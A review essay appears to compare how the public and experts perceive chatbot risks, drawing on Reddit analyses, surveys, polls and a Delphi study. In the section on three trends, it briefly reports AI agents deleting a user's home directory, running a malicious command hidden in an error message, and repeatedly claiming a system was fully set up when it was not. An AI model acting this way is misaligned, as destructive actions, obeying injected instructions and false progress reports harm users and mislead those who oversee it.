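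In the broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They compared Reddit posts from before and after each disruption, using other forums as controls. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. Several of these increases were larger when the disruption removed features the relationship depended on.

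These results don't apply to updates in general, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was evidence that they reacted badly. They also measured what people expressed across whole forums, so part of the increase may come from upset people posting more often.

A company can be right to make a change that causes grief. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a fourteen-year-old's suicide, and the ban distressed some of the people it was meant to protect. It may be more useful to ask how to end such relationships. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an interaction with an AI ended. Rowe and colleagues recommend advance notice, a gradual transition and a way to export old conversations.

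### What the reliability figures support

To test the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that Gemini had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Fifteen of the accepted posts did not concern harm from AI, and one of the rejected posts did. Precision (the share of accepted posts that were relevant) was therefore 0.70, and recall (the share of relevant posts that were accepted) was 0.97.

If the precision holds for the whole dataset, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts do not describe harm from AI. The researchers expected the later sorting to remove these, but only about 22,000 posts are listed under "other" in the published counts. Many of the 170,000 are therefore probably in a category where they don't belong.

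The recall figure is too optimistic for the full collection, because Gemini rejected about 90% of all posts, not half. If it wrongly rejected one in 50 of those 5.2 million posts, it missed roughly 100,000, and recall was closer to 0.80. One mistake is also too few to estimate an error rate. If the true rate was one in 20, recall was about 0.61.

The researchers checked the 129 category labels on 60 posts. Each researcher judged whether all, some or none of a post's labels were correct. They agreed on 71.7% of the posts. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.645 by AC1 but only 0.31 by kappa. After settling their disagreements, they accepted 89.2% of the labels.

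Most of the labels Gemini assigns are probably defensible. The researchers judged labels that Gemini had already assigned, so the check does not show whether two people would independently choose the same ones. It also does not show how many labels Gemini left out. With 59 possible labels and only 129 examples, the sample gives almost no information about the accuracy of any single label, including grief.

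Sudden changes are more trustworthy than the totals. If Gemini makes errors at about the same rate every week, those errors cannot explain a spike in the week a company retires a model.

### Three trends

Rowe and colleagues chose three trends to illustrate different patterns of growth. Complaints about agents, AI systems that can act on a user's computer or accounts, rose steeply in early 2026 as these products spread. An agent deleted one user's entire home directory while they were away. Another user's coding agent ran a malicious command hidden in an error message, which let a hacker into the computer. Users also struggled to find out what an agent had done. One agent kept reporting that a system was fully set up when part of it did not exist.

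Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI grew more steadily. Many came from employees whose managers did not understand AI's limits but told them to use it, leaving the employees to correct its output. This trend is only partly about chatbots.

Grief over companions came in bursts. The largest bursts followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when it first withdrew GPT-4o, and its permanent retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026. Smaller ones followed Character.AI's age restrictions and its removal of older models in spring 2026. The posts appeared within days of each event, so monitoring them could be much faster than revising an expert taxonomy. But Rowe and colleagues built the category for this grief after these events, so they haven't yet shown that such monitoring can recognize a new harm as it emerges.

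The total number of posts also grew over the 18 months, but the choice of forums probably exaggerates this growth. The researchers selected forums that had many complaints about AI in May and June 2026, which favors forums where the subject had recently become popular and leaves out those where it had faded.

### Whose complaints appear on Reddit

Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and more educated than the general population. Rowe and colleagues warn that the taxonomy probably underrepresents harms to older adults, women, non-English speakers and marginalized groups. They did not systematically test Gemini on posts in languages other than English.

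The counts also depend on which groups have a place to complain. Unfair treatment of gig workers accounts for 34,023 posts and discrimination against demographic groups for 5,546, but delivery drivers and paid data labelers have their own forums. Drivers also see every payment, whereas someone an algorithm rejected because of their race may never find out. The counts therefore do not show that unfair pay algorithms are six times as common or harmful as discriminatory ones.

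Users who do not notice a harm will not post about it. Some posts may not come from people, since Reddit now contains text written by AI.

The researchers acknowledge that they looked for problems that better design could solve, and that labor economists or environmental scientists might have emphasized other categories. Gemini grouped the concepts, and nobody knows whether human researchers or a different model would have grouped them the same way.

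Reddit has an advantage over interviews and surveys in which people give their names, because its users can write anonymously, which makes it easier to admit to missing a chatbot.

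## Risk categories turned into survey questions

Reddit shows only the complaints that people choose to post. A survey can also reach people who would never write about a chatbot, and all respondents answer the same questions. Factor analysis of their answers can then test whether they draw the same distinctions as the experts who wrote a taxonomy.

### Thirteen questions about chatbot output

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, surveyed 123 Americans on Prolific in December 2024. About 60% used chatbots more than once a week. The survey asked them to rate, based on their own experience, how likely a chatbot was to produce each of 13 kinds of output, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). The researchers based nine of these on DeepMind's 21 risks and the other four on research into toxic language.

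These are the items from the pilot in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, and the respondents seem to be the same people. Although Tolsdorf and colleagues reported 122 pilot respondents, the two papers print identical loadings for the trust questionnaire. The later paper seems to be a fuller analysis of the same answers, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

Factor analysis sorted 12 of the items into three groups of four. The last column gives the closest of DeepMind's six areas.

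| Group and mean rating | Output | Loading | Closest DeepMind area |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination (2.16)** | Reinforces harmful stereotypes | 0.92 | Discrimination |
| | Reinforces norms that exclude some groups | 0.80 | Discrimination |
| | Promotes stereotypes by implying a gender or ethnic identity | 0.63 | Human-computer interaction |
| | Insults or stereotypes a person or group | 0.55 | Discrimination |
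| **Offensive language (1.69)** | Contains profanities, identity attacks or insults | 1.00 | Discrimination |
| | Contains swear words or obscene language | 0.91 | Discrimination |
| | Encourages violence or harm, including self-harm | 0.69 | Discrimination |
| | Threatens people or incites violence | 0.62 | Discrimination |
| **Unhelpful output and misinformation (2.86)** | Is less helpful in some languages or dialects | 0.84 | Discrimination |
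| | Is less helpful for different social groups | 0.77 | Discrimination |
| | Spreads false or misleading information | 0.74 | Misinformation |
| | Causes real harm through incorrect information, such as medical advice | 0.59 | Misinformation |

The remaining item was about output that is hateful toward a group because of its race, religion or another characteristic. It loaded about equally on the discrimination factor (0.40) and the misinformation factor (0.37), so the researchers dropped it. The final groups therefore lack the item closest to what most people mean by hate speech.

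The two misinformation risks stayed together, as on DeepMind's list, but respondents' answers split DeepMind's area of discrimination, hate speech and exclusion among all three groups. The answers separated stereotypes from swearing and threats, which makes sense because a polite sentence can be racist.

DeepMind's researchers treat it as a form of discrimination when a chatbot works less well for some languages or social groups. More surprisingly, respondents rated this problem much as they rated false information. Respondents may have seen both as signs of a chatbot that isn't very good. Someone who uses a chatbot only in English also has little experience of how well it works in other languages, and may rely on a general opinion of its quality.

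Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was high for each group (0.85 to 0.90). But the groups' scores were correlated (0.50 to 0.69), so people who expected one kind of bad output tended to expect the others. This helps explain why the items also made sense as a single factor in the pilot.

The loading of 1.00 is also suspicious, because it would mean that the factor completely accounts for people's answers to that item. Such a value can come from a small sample or from items that repeat each other, as the ones on profanities and swear words do.

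Tolsdorf and colleagues also found that the differences between the three average ratings were too large to be easily explained by chance. This shows that respondents thought some outputs were more likely than others, but it isn't evidence that they see them as different kinds of risk, since people can also think some risks of the same kind are more likely than others.

The paper gives mean ratings for groups of items but not for individual items. This matters most for the highest-rated group (2.86), which combines false information with poor service for some groups of people. Respondents may have thought false information quite likely and poor service unlikely, or the reverse.

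### What the questionnaire leaves out

The researchers excluded three of DeepMind's areas: human-computer interaction harms, malicious uses, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They explain that these involve abstract, large-scale or indirect effects that fall outside a person's own conversations with a chatbot. This is a good reason to leave out the electricity that models consume, but a poor one for leaving out overreliance or manipulation, which happen to individual users in ordinary conversations. For example, a companion chatbot might tell a fifteen-year-old that it will be sad if he logs off.

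Tolsdorf and colleagues give a better reason for omitting anthropomorphism, which is that people may not notice when they anthropomorphize a chatbot. A question such as "Do you trust the chatbot too much because it seems human?" would be hard to answer accurately. But people can report some of the effects, as participants in Chandra and colleagues' survey did when they described over-reliance and attachment in their own words.

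The item on stereotypes and implied identity does come from the excluded area of human-computer interaction, but the survey's wording changes its meaning. DeepMind's researchers were worried about a product's persona, such as an obedient assistant with a woman's name. The survey item refers to outputs, so a respondent could easily take it to mean what a chatbot writes about women. This probably explains why it ended up with the other items on stereotypes.

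The survey also omits privacy, although the researchers do not list information hazards among the areas they excluded. It therefore covers two of the six areas, plus one reworded item from a third. It shows how people categorize bad output, a narrower question than whether they see chatbot risks as DeepMind does. The answers don't show whether respondents would group manipulation with false information, because both mislead the user, or with privacy, because a company can profit from both.

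### Three types of user

The survey also measured trust and fairness. The researchers used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of scores, much as factor analysis groups questions, and named the three types of respondents they found.

| | Hesitant Skeptics (37 people) | Cautious Trusters (42) | Confident Adopters (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of unhelpful output and misinformation | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
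| Risk of discrimination | 3.15 | 2.06 | 1.43 |
| Risk of offensive language | 2.29 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Trust that chatbots mean well | 2.50 | 3.54 | 3.58 |
| Trust that chatbots are reliable | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Fairness and honesty of output | 2.68 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| Use chatbots more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |

All three types rank the risks in the same order, with misinformation first and offensive language last. The Cautious Trusters see more risk than the Confident Adopters, but the two groups trust chatbots about equally. Trust is therefore more than the absence of perceived risk, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other.

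Frequent users were more likely to be Confident Adopters. Using chatbots may reassure people, or people who are already confident may use them more, and we cannot tell which from a survey taken at one moment. Two in five Hesitant Skeptics used chatbots more than once a week, so a low opinion of chatbots does not necessarily stop people from using them. Hesitant Skeptics were more often non-heterosexual than other respondents, but this finding is based on about 13 people.

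The number of types is partly the researchers' choice. Five types fit best by one measure, but they settled on three because a fourth brought no significant improvement and three were easier to interpret. The Confident Adopters' rating for offensive language is exactly 1.00 with no variation, so all 44 answered "very unlikely" to all four items. The type may be defined in large part by that shared answer.

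Ratings of fairness fell as the perceived risk of misinformation rose (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation with the perceived risk of discrimination was slightly weaker (−0.58). This difference is small for a sample of this size, and it is partly a result of the questionnaire, whose fairness items ask about accurate output and honest explanations as well as bias. Still, people who call a chatbot "unfair" in a survey may partly mean that it gives wrong information.

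### Ten risks in one score

Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger sample in *LLMs for health*. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,388 adults from a Dutch panel drawn from a random sample of households in the population register. About 57% had used an AI chatbot and 11% had never heard of one. People with higher education were somewhat overrepresented (47% of the sample, against 37% of the population).

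Each participant read two scenarios and imagined themselves in each. For example, they might have anemia and ask a chatbot questions after seeing a doctor, or have an eating disorder and want the chatbot to summarize a long letter from their psychologist. After each scenario, they rated ten risks adapted from DeepMind's list, such as that the chatbot "could leak private information", on a scale from 1 ("totally disagree" that this is a risk) to 5 ("totally agree").

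The researchers averaged the ten answers into one score, which had a mean of 3.54. This is higher than any of the American averages, but it does not mean the Dutch are more worried. American respondents were asked how likely an output was, whereas Dutch respondents were asked whether something was a risk. A person can agree that a leak is a risk and still think it is very unlikely.

People who perceived more risk were slightly less willing to use a chatbot for health questions and to share personal information with it. When the researchers considered risks and benefits together, a person one standard deviation above the average on perceived risk scored about 0.16 standard deviations lower on intention to use, or roughly a sixth of a point on the five-point scale. The same difference in perceived benefits went with a score 0.51 standard deviations higher, or about half a point. The results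 for sharing information were similar (−0.18 for risks and 0.46 for benefits).

Beets and colleagues suggest that benefits matter more than risks because some risks do not affect the user directly and bad advice may be noticed only after it has done damage. Both explanations are reasonable, but averaging the ten risks may also have weakened the link. If fear of a leak strongly discouraged people from sharing medical data and the other nine risks made no difference, the average would show only a weak link, and a company that wanted to address people's concerns would not learn that it should start with privacy.

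The article reports no results for individual risks. The researchers did a factor analysis of the ten items, which they put in an online appendix, but they used the average for their main results. They leave the question of which risks people perceive most strongly for future research.

They also report an alpha of about 0.87 for the ten items, which they call good. A high alpha does not show that the items measure only one thing. In its standardized form, alpha depends on the number of items, $k$, and the average correlation between pairs of items, $\bar r$:

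$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

With ten items, an alpha of 0.87 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.40. Suppose five of the items concerned privacy and five concerned false information, with correlations of 0.65 within each set and 0.20 between the two sets. The average over all 45 pairs would be 0.40 and alpha would be 0.87, even though respondents clearly distinguished the two subjects.

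The same study also asked three questions about how people deal with a medical worry. These had an alpha of only 0.48, so Beets and colleagues analyzed them separately instead of averaging them. People who would ask a specialist many questions were less willing to use a chatbot (−0.09), while people who would search for more information themselves were more willing (0.09). An average would have largely canceled out these opposite tendencies. Answers about the ten risks are more consistent with one another, so averaging them probably wouldn't cancel out their differences completely, but it could still hide important ones.

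The comparisons between groups have the same problem. People with higher education perceived more risk than people with less, and left-wing voters more than right-wing voters, but the score does not show whether they worried about the same things. Average risk also did not change noticeably between more and less sensitive health conditions. A leak may well seem worse to someone imagining an eating disorder than to someone imagining anemia, but one privacy item out of ten could move the average only slightly.

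### Stories instead of categories

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used short stories in its survey rather than a taxonomy's abstract descriptions, such as "exclusionary language". (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who coded Reddit posts.) The team started from a taxonomy of "failure modes", recurring ways in which generative AI, its makers or its users cause harm. They chose 12 and wrote two stories for each, mostly based on real incidents. The stories feature a fictional chatbot, Waso, so that opinions about ChatGPT would not affect the answers.

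| Situation | What goes wrong | Intended failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| You want nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy | Waso suggests one that contains nuts | Failure of commonsense reasoning |
| You look for fun places to visit nearby | Waso gives a real person's name, address and phone number | Problematic data collection and use |
| Your dog has diarrhea | Waso recommends euthanasia and lists clinics | Lack of transparency about the model's limits |
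| Your teacher wants students to write their own essays | Classmates have Waso write theirs | Undisclosed or unwelcome use |

In August 2025 the researchers recruited 960 Americans through Prolific and gave each of them one scenario. Half read only the situation and had to think of something that could go wrong. The other half also read about the failure and rated how likely it was to happen in the real world. Everyone then described a possible consequence and said who should deal with the harms of generative AI. Each of the 24 scenarios had two versions, so only about 20 people saw each version.

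Eight experts checked the 24 scenarios, with four experts assigned to each. They chose the failure modes they thought explained the story, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed in 21 scenarios. This was a lenient test, because it is easier to accept an explanation than to arrive at it independently. In four scenarios, at least three experts had also picked a failure mode other than the intended one. The researchers moved two of the disputed scenarios to a different failure mode and settled the third by discussion. Experts found the categories hard to separate even with the definitions in front of them, so members of the public can hardly be expected to reproduce them.

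When participants had to think of a problem themselves, 26.7% described hallucination and 27.8% described poor output, such as text that sounded robotic. Few mentioned malicious use, problematic data collection or a lack of transparency about what a model can do. Li and colleagues conclude that people are widely aware of failures they can see in the output but often unaware of those that come from how companies collect data and release products.

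The first half of this conclusion is well supported. It also reveals a gap in the taxonomy, whose failure modes did not include "poor or unsatisfactory output". The researchers added this category when they read the answers, and it became the most common problem. They also added consequences missing from the experts' list of harms, including lost productivity and trouble at school or work for using AI without permission.

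The second half is weaker, because people may not mention a problem they would recognize if asked about it. A person asked what could go wrong with a nut-free dinner will think of nuts, and has no reason to bring up how a company obtained its training data. The researchers also acknowledge that most scenarios cast participants as users, which may have kept them from thinking of users as a source of harm.

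Some categories add to this difficulty because they name a cause rather than an event. Someone who read about the sick dog would probably say that Waso might give terrible advice. A coder would then record a hallucination or poor output rather than a lack of transparency about the model's limits, even if the person knew that companies exaggerate what their chatbots can do.

Some answers do suggest real unawareness, such as one participant's description of AI as "non biased and fact based". Non-users of generative AI brought up data collection more often than users did, and one said generative AI was built on theft. But non-users made up only 6.5% of the sample. About 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that the researchers cite, so the findings mainly describe people who know these products well.

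### Risks follow the situation

The scenarios also show that the same kind of failure can suggest very different risks. In a story about a trivia night, Waso claims that no African country begins with "K". Li and colleagues assigned this the same failure mode as the recipe with nuts, but participants associated the trivia story with wasted time and false beliefs, and the recipe story with physical injury. Within each story, they named similar risks whether or not they had read about the failure. Most people seem to infer the risks from what they are using the chatbot for, which fits Chandra and colleagues' decision to record context separately from behavior.

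The wording of the question also affects which concerns come up. Before reading a scenario, participants explained their opinion of generative AI's impact. Job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%) were prominent among the negative answers. The scenarios drew out more physical, financial and legal risks. The survey needed both kinds of question to show how much people worry about these risks as well as about society.

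Li and colleagues' participants thought most failures and risks likely, whereas those in Tolsdorf and colleagues' survey thought most risks unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect this is because realistic stories make risks easier to imagine. They may be right, but the surveys also asked about different things. Swearing and threats are rare in ordinary use of the main chatbots, while students often hand in essays written by AI. All the participants who read about the essays rated that scenario "very likely", and only one person chose that rating for a story in which Waso summarizes an article as gibberish. In addition, half of the participants rated a problem they had just thought of themselves, and people tend to think of plausible problems first. To isolate the effect of storytelling, researchers would have to present the same risk to some people as a story and to others as an abstract item.

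On responsibility, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and 11.6% named users. The French digital ethics committee also divided responsibility among several parties.

### The call for validated scales

Each of these surveys used its own questions, so their results cannot be combined or compared directly. Tolsdorf and colleagues found the same problem in how researchers measure the perceived fairness of AI. Of 43 earlier studies, 19 relied on a single question, and 15 reused or adapted existing questions, mostly from research on how fairly employers treat their staff. Only one of the 43 had even partly validated its measure.

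Validating a scale means collecting evidence that it measures what it is supposed to and does so consistently. An important step is confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether new respondents' answers fit groups of items specified in advance. The researchers caution against treating the three groups of chatbot risks as established until the groups have passed such a test.

Validating a questionnaire once may not be enough. Tolsdorf and colleagues discarded the most cited of 11 validated AI literacy scales, and in their pilot 47 of its 66 pairs of items were only weakly correlated. They therefore want researchers to agree on which ideas most need a common scale, and to share failed validations as well as successful ones. A public record of failures would be especially useful because a team choosing a questionnaire today may see only the paper that reported success.

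*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) introduces a scale for measuring perceived bias in language models that people use for emotional support. Users who perceived more bias trusted the models less and saw fewer benefits in them. The scale covers one risk in one kind of use, and the paper recommends testing it in other settings.

A narrow scale of this kind is easier to validate than a questionnaire on every risk of chatbots. Li and colleagues doubt that a questionnaire that broad is practical, because people keep finding new uses for generative AI and each brings new risks. They propose failure modes as a more stable basis for questions, to be used alongside lists of risks. Their results show a drawback of this approach, since failure modes describe how things go wrong and people mostly talked about what might happen to them.

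Validation also cannot fix a poor selection of questions. To find out which questions are missing, researchers would need open-ended answers like those that led Li and colleagues to add new categories.

### Asking users to look for problems

All of these surveys depend on what respondents have noticed or can imagine. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined this by having 254 Americans search a chatbot's answers for anything problematic, questionable or unfair and flag what they found. The participants held 551 conversations, mostly on subjects related to their everyday use.

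Participants often did not find the problems they expected. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

Trusting a chatbot more after looking for faults and finding none can be reasonable. A person who expects political bias and finds none has some evidence against it, although a few questions are a small test. The increase in trust is harder to justify among people who did find problems, unless the problems were milder than they had feared. The search may also have had little to do with the increase, since spending time with a fluent and helpful chatbot might have produced the same effect.

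The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* suggests that participants took the chatbot's answers to be deliberate and reasoned, and judged it by superficial signs such as a professional tone, quick replies, the mere presence of citations and, especially, how useful it was. Users tended to check for obvious problems, such as political favoritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could overlook subtler social bias.

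These findings make the low rating for discrimination in the 2024 survey harder to interpret. Respondents answered from their own experience, and discrimination is hard to notice in a single conversation. If a chatbot recommends nursing to a woman who asks for career advice, she cannot tell whether it would have recommended medicine to a man. Unless she asked again as a man, probably many times, she would have no reason to change her survey answer from "unlikely" to "likely".

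## What people say in population surveys

Most surveys built from taxonomies rely on paid volunteers and ask about risks that researchers have chosen. Polling organizations also choose their questions, but they recruit representative samples, and some let people answer in their own words.

Few polls are about chatbots alone. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, of which 99 concerned AI in general and only 16 generative AI. People tended to support AI that assists a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and were more skeptical where it replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties. Because opinions vary with the use, answers about "AI" are weak evidence about chatbots unless respondents have chatbots in mind, and many do not. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what type of AI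 came to mind first, chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

### Questions about chatbots

In the same survey, 51% of adults said they did not use chatbots. Pew showed these 2,502 people five statements and asked to what extent each was "a reason why you do not use" chatbots.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
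|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Of the reasons in the table, only privacy and accuracy also appear in taxonomies of ethical issues, and about half of non-users cited each as a major reason. Pew did not list bias, manipulation or dependence as possible reasons, so the table cannot show how they would have ranked.

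The sample is much better than a group of volunteers, but the response rate was only 3%, counting refusals at every stage of recruitment. Although Pew weights the answers to match the adult population, weighting cannot fully correct for attitudes that make some people more willing to take surveys.

Pew asked about emotional support in a separate survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports whether respondents thought chatbots did more to help or to hurt people who turn to them for three kinds of problem. The table leaves out respondents who answered "neither".

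| Problem | Age group | More to hurt | More to help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loneliness** | All adults | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| | 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% |
| | 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% |
| **Depression** | All adults | 36% | 17% | 33% |
| | 18–29 | 41% | 23% | 20% |
| | 65 and over | 32% | 8% | 46% |
| **Stress** | All adults | 29% | 22% | 31% |
| | 18–29 | 32% | 30% | 21% |
| | 65 and over | 27% | 13% | 44% |

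Asian adults were the exception to the negative balance of opinion on loneliness. Among them, 37% thought chatbots did more to help and 25% thought they did more to hurt, though Pew surveyed only Asian adults who speak English.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend heavily on the definition. In Pew's February survey, 4% of all adults said they used them "for companionship". Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center counted 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users" in a May survey. Its definition, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), covers seven purposes, from romantic chat to entertainment and advice on personal matters. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to word an apology to a friend could count as a companion user under Elon's definition but would probably answer "no" to Pew's question.

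### Questions about AI in general

People also worry about privacy and accuracy when asked about AI in general. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to make it more secure. In Britain, the government's science and technology department (DSIT) surveyed people between November 2025 and March 2026, and 74% were concerned that information produced by AI might be inaccurate.

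These are answers to closed questions, in which the pollster names the problem. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey that included an open question. Of 5,023 US adults, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think critically (27%). The next reasons, as summarized by New Space Economy (2025), were inaccurate information (18%), loss of human control (17%), malicious uses such as scams (11%) and lost jobs (9%). One man said that criminals could frame innocent people by faking their voices and faces.

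The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The survey asked about eight specific uses of AI, including general-purpose language models and mental health chatbots, rather than AI in general. Across all eight, people's main concerns were errors, a lack of transparency in how decisions are made, and overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgment.

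The British survey and the taxonomies use "overreliance" for different concerns. In the survey, it can mean that a doctor trusts software instead of examining a scan (64% worried about this for cancer detection). On DeepMind's list, it means that a user trusts a chatbot too much, and in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, it means emotional overreliance. Matching the lists by label would therefore show agreement on a concern that the survey's respondents may never have considered.

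### What people mention without a list

Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022), in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, objected that closed questions make people think of the ethical problems they mention. Between May 2020 and April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they had a German polling firm ask 14,988 adults in 15 surveys which AI issues "have been of most concern to you personally" in recent times. Respondents could give up to three answers in their own words.

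Just over half of respondents (51.4%) had not been concerned with AI at all. Of the 6,221 people who named something, 66.3% named an application and 15.2% named an ethical issue. Among the applications, autonomous driving and other forms of mobility had 2,087 mentions. Control of AI was the most common ethical issue with 262 mentions, while transparency had 32 and fairness had 5.

Germans may still have been troubled by ethical problems despite these numbers. "Concern" here meant a subject that had occupied people's minds, which is why the answers include medicine and smart homes. Someone who wrote "self-driving cars" may have been thinking about who is to blame for a crash. The coders also gave each answer only one code. They put "job loss due to automation" under job loss rather than ethics, although DeepMind's list includes worse employment among its ethical and social risks. Agreement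 between the coders was good (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82), but they measured it on 150 answers, which probably included none about fairness.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that deals more directly with chatbots. It surveyed 200 US adults through Prolific in April 2026 about chatbots and robots that can read people's feelings and intentions and respond suitably. Participants described any concerns about the risks or harms of such agents, or wrote that they had none.

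| Concern | Share of the 200 participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Less or poorer human connection | 16.5% |
| Data privacy | 16.5% |
| Overreliance | 14.0% |
| Misuse of data | 11.5% |
| Accountability and regulation | 10.0% |
| Manipulation | 10.0% |
| Incorrect answers | 10.0% |
| Lost jobs | 9.5% |
| Overestimating the agent's social understanding | 8.0% |
| Weaker human abilities | 4.0% |

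Participants named far more ethical issues than the Germans had, but most of the difference is probably due to the question, which asked directly about harms. Earlier parts of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Before the open question, participants had rated 12 scenarios and been told to assume that the agent stored their data and performed at least as well as an average person. The first assumption could bring privacy to mind, and the second could make errors seem less of a problem.

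No category in the study covers bias or discrimination. Two researchers developed the categories from 20 responses and tested them on 30 more, with an alpha of 0.89. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then coded the rest and could assign only these categories. The researchers checked the results for missing labels, but a concern that nobody raised in the early responses could still have been missed. Mathur and colleagues do not present their percentages as estimates for the US population.

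### Who asks the public, and why

The public's apparent worries also depend on why researchers ask about them. *Publics' views on ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* (Machado, Silva and Neiva, 2023) reviewed 64 papers that reported such views, mostly on health care and public services. Participants came mainly from the general public and professional groups, and almost none of the samples were random.

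The most common motive, present in 33 papers, was innovation, which means treating the public as a source of knowledge that can improve the technology. Legitimation, which means promoting trust in AI and acceptance of it, was a motive in 29. Few researchers wanted to address past injustice or exclusion. A paper could involve several motives, though 37 involved only one.

The papers dealt most often with human agency and oversight, followed by privacy. Fairness, transparency and accountability received less attention. A count of the public's concerns across these papers would therefore partly reflect researchers' interests. For example, a team that wants people to accept a hospital's new software has more reason to ask whether a doctor should check the results than whether the hospital should have bought it.

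### Experts' rankings

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

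Experts estimated how much harm each risk in their own field would cause over five years if organizations took no further precautions. They did this by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. All the experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows both results beside the reasons Americans gave Pew in 2025.

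| Rank | Experts: expected severity (out of 5) | Experts: in their top three concerns | Public: reasons for rating AI's risks as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) | Weaker abilities and connections (27%) |
| 2 | Competition between developers or states (3.49) | Concentration of power (23.5%) | Inaccurate information (18%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) | Loss of control (17%) |
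| 4 | Concentration of power (3.47) | Loss of a shared reality (21.6%) | Malicious use (11%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) | Lost jobs (9%) |

False information is the clearest overlap between the public's concerns and the experts'. The public's first concern, however, has no counterpart in either of the experts' top-five lists, and overreliance, the closest of the 24 categories, ranked only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues' severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not loneliness, dependence or mental distress, so the low rank doesn't show that experts consider the concern trivial. When the experts chose their top concerns without the scale, overreliance rose to eighth.

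The two groups also answered different questions. The experts compared 24 risks with supplied definitions, while Pew's respondents wrote down whatever came to mind. The experts' five-year deadline may favor sudden disasters over slow changes in how people think and live. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 of them judged each risk. People who specialize in a risk may be unusually worried about it. The five highest severity scores differ very little. Neither ranking is about chatbots, so weapons' high ranking does not show that experts consider an ordinary chatbot conversation dangerous.

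### Where polls and taxonomies disagree

Privacy and false information are the leading ethical reasons Americans give for avoiding chatbots, and both also rank high in taxonomies. DeepMind's taxonomy has a separate area for each, and privacy came first in Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' count of papers on therapy chatbots.

The fear that people will think less for themselves or grow apart from one another ranks much higher in polls than in taxonomies. It was the most common reason people gave in Pew's open question, and human connection tied for first among the concerns in Mathur and colleagues' study. Taxonomies cover parts of this fear. The French committee discusses dependence under long-term effects, and Gabriel and colleagues include lost opportunities for personal development. But none of DeepMind's 21 risks is about losing skills or friendships, and most frameworks in the MIT repository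 leave out overreliance. Loss of control is also prominent in the open answers but missing from most lists made for chatbots, though the broader MIT list has a category for AI that pursues its own goals.

Bias is the main concern that ranks high in taxonomies but not in surveys. Unfair discrimination is the most widely covered risk in the MIT repository, yet it had five mentions in the German surveys, counting fairness of every kind, and is absent from the American categories and from Pew's five main reasons. Transparency also ranks high in taxonomies and low in open answers, but it was among the top concerns in the British survey when people chose from a list.

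### Why the rankings differ

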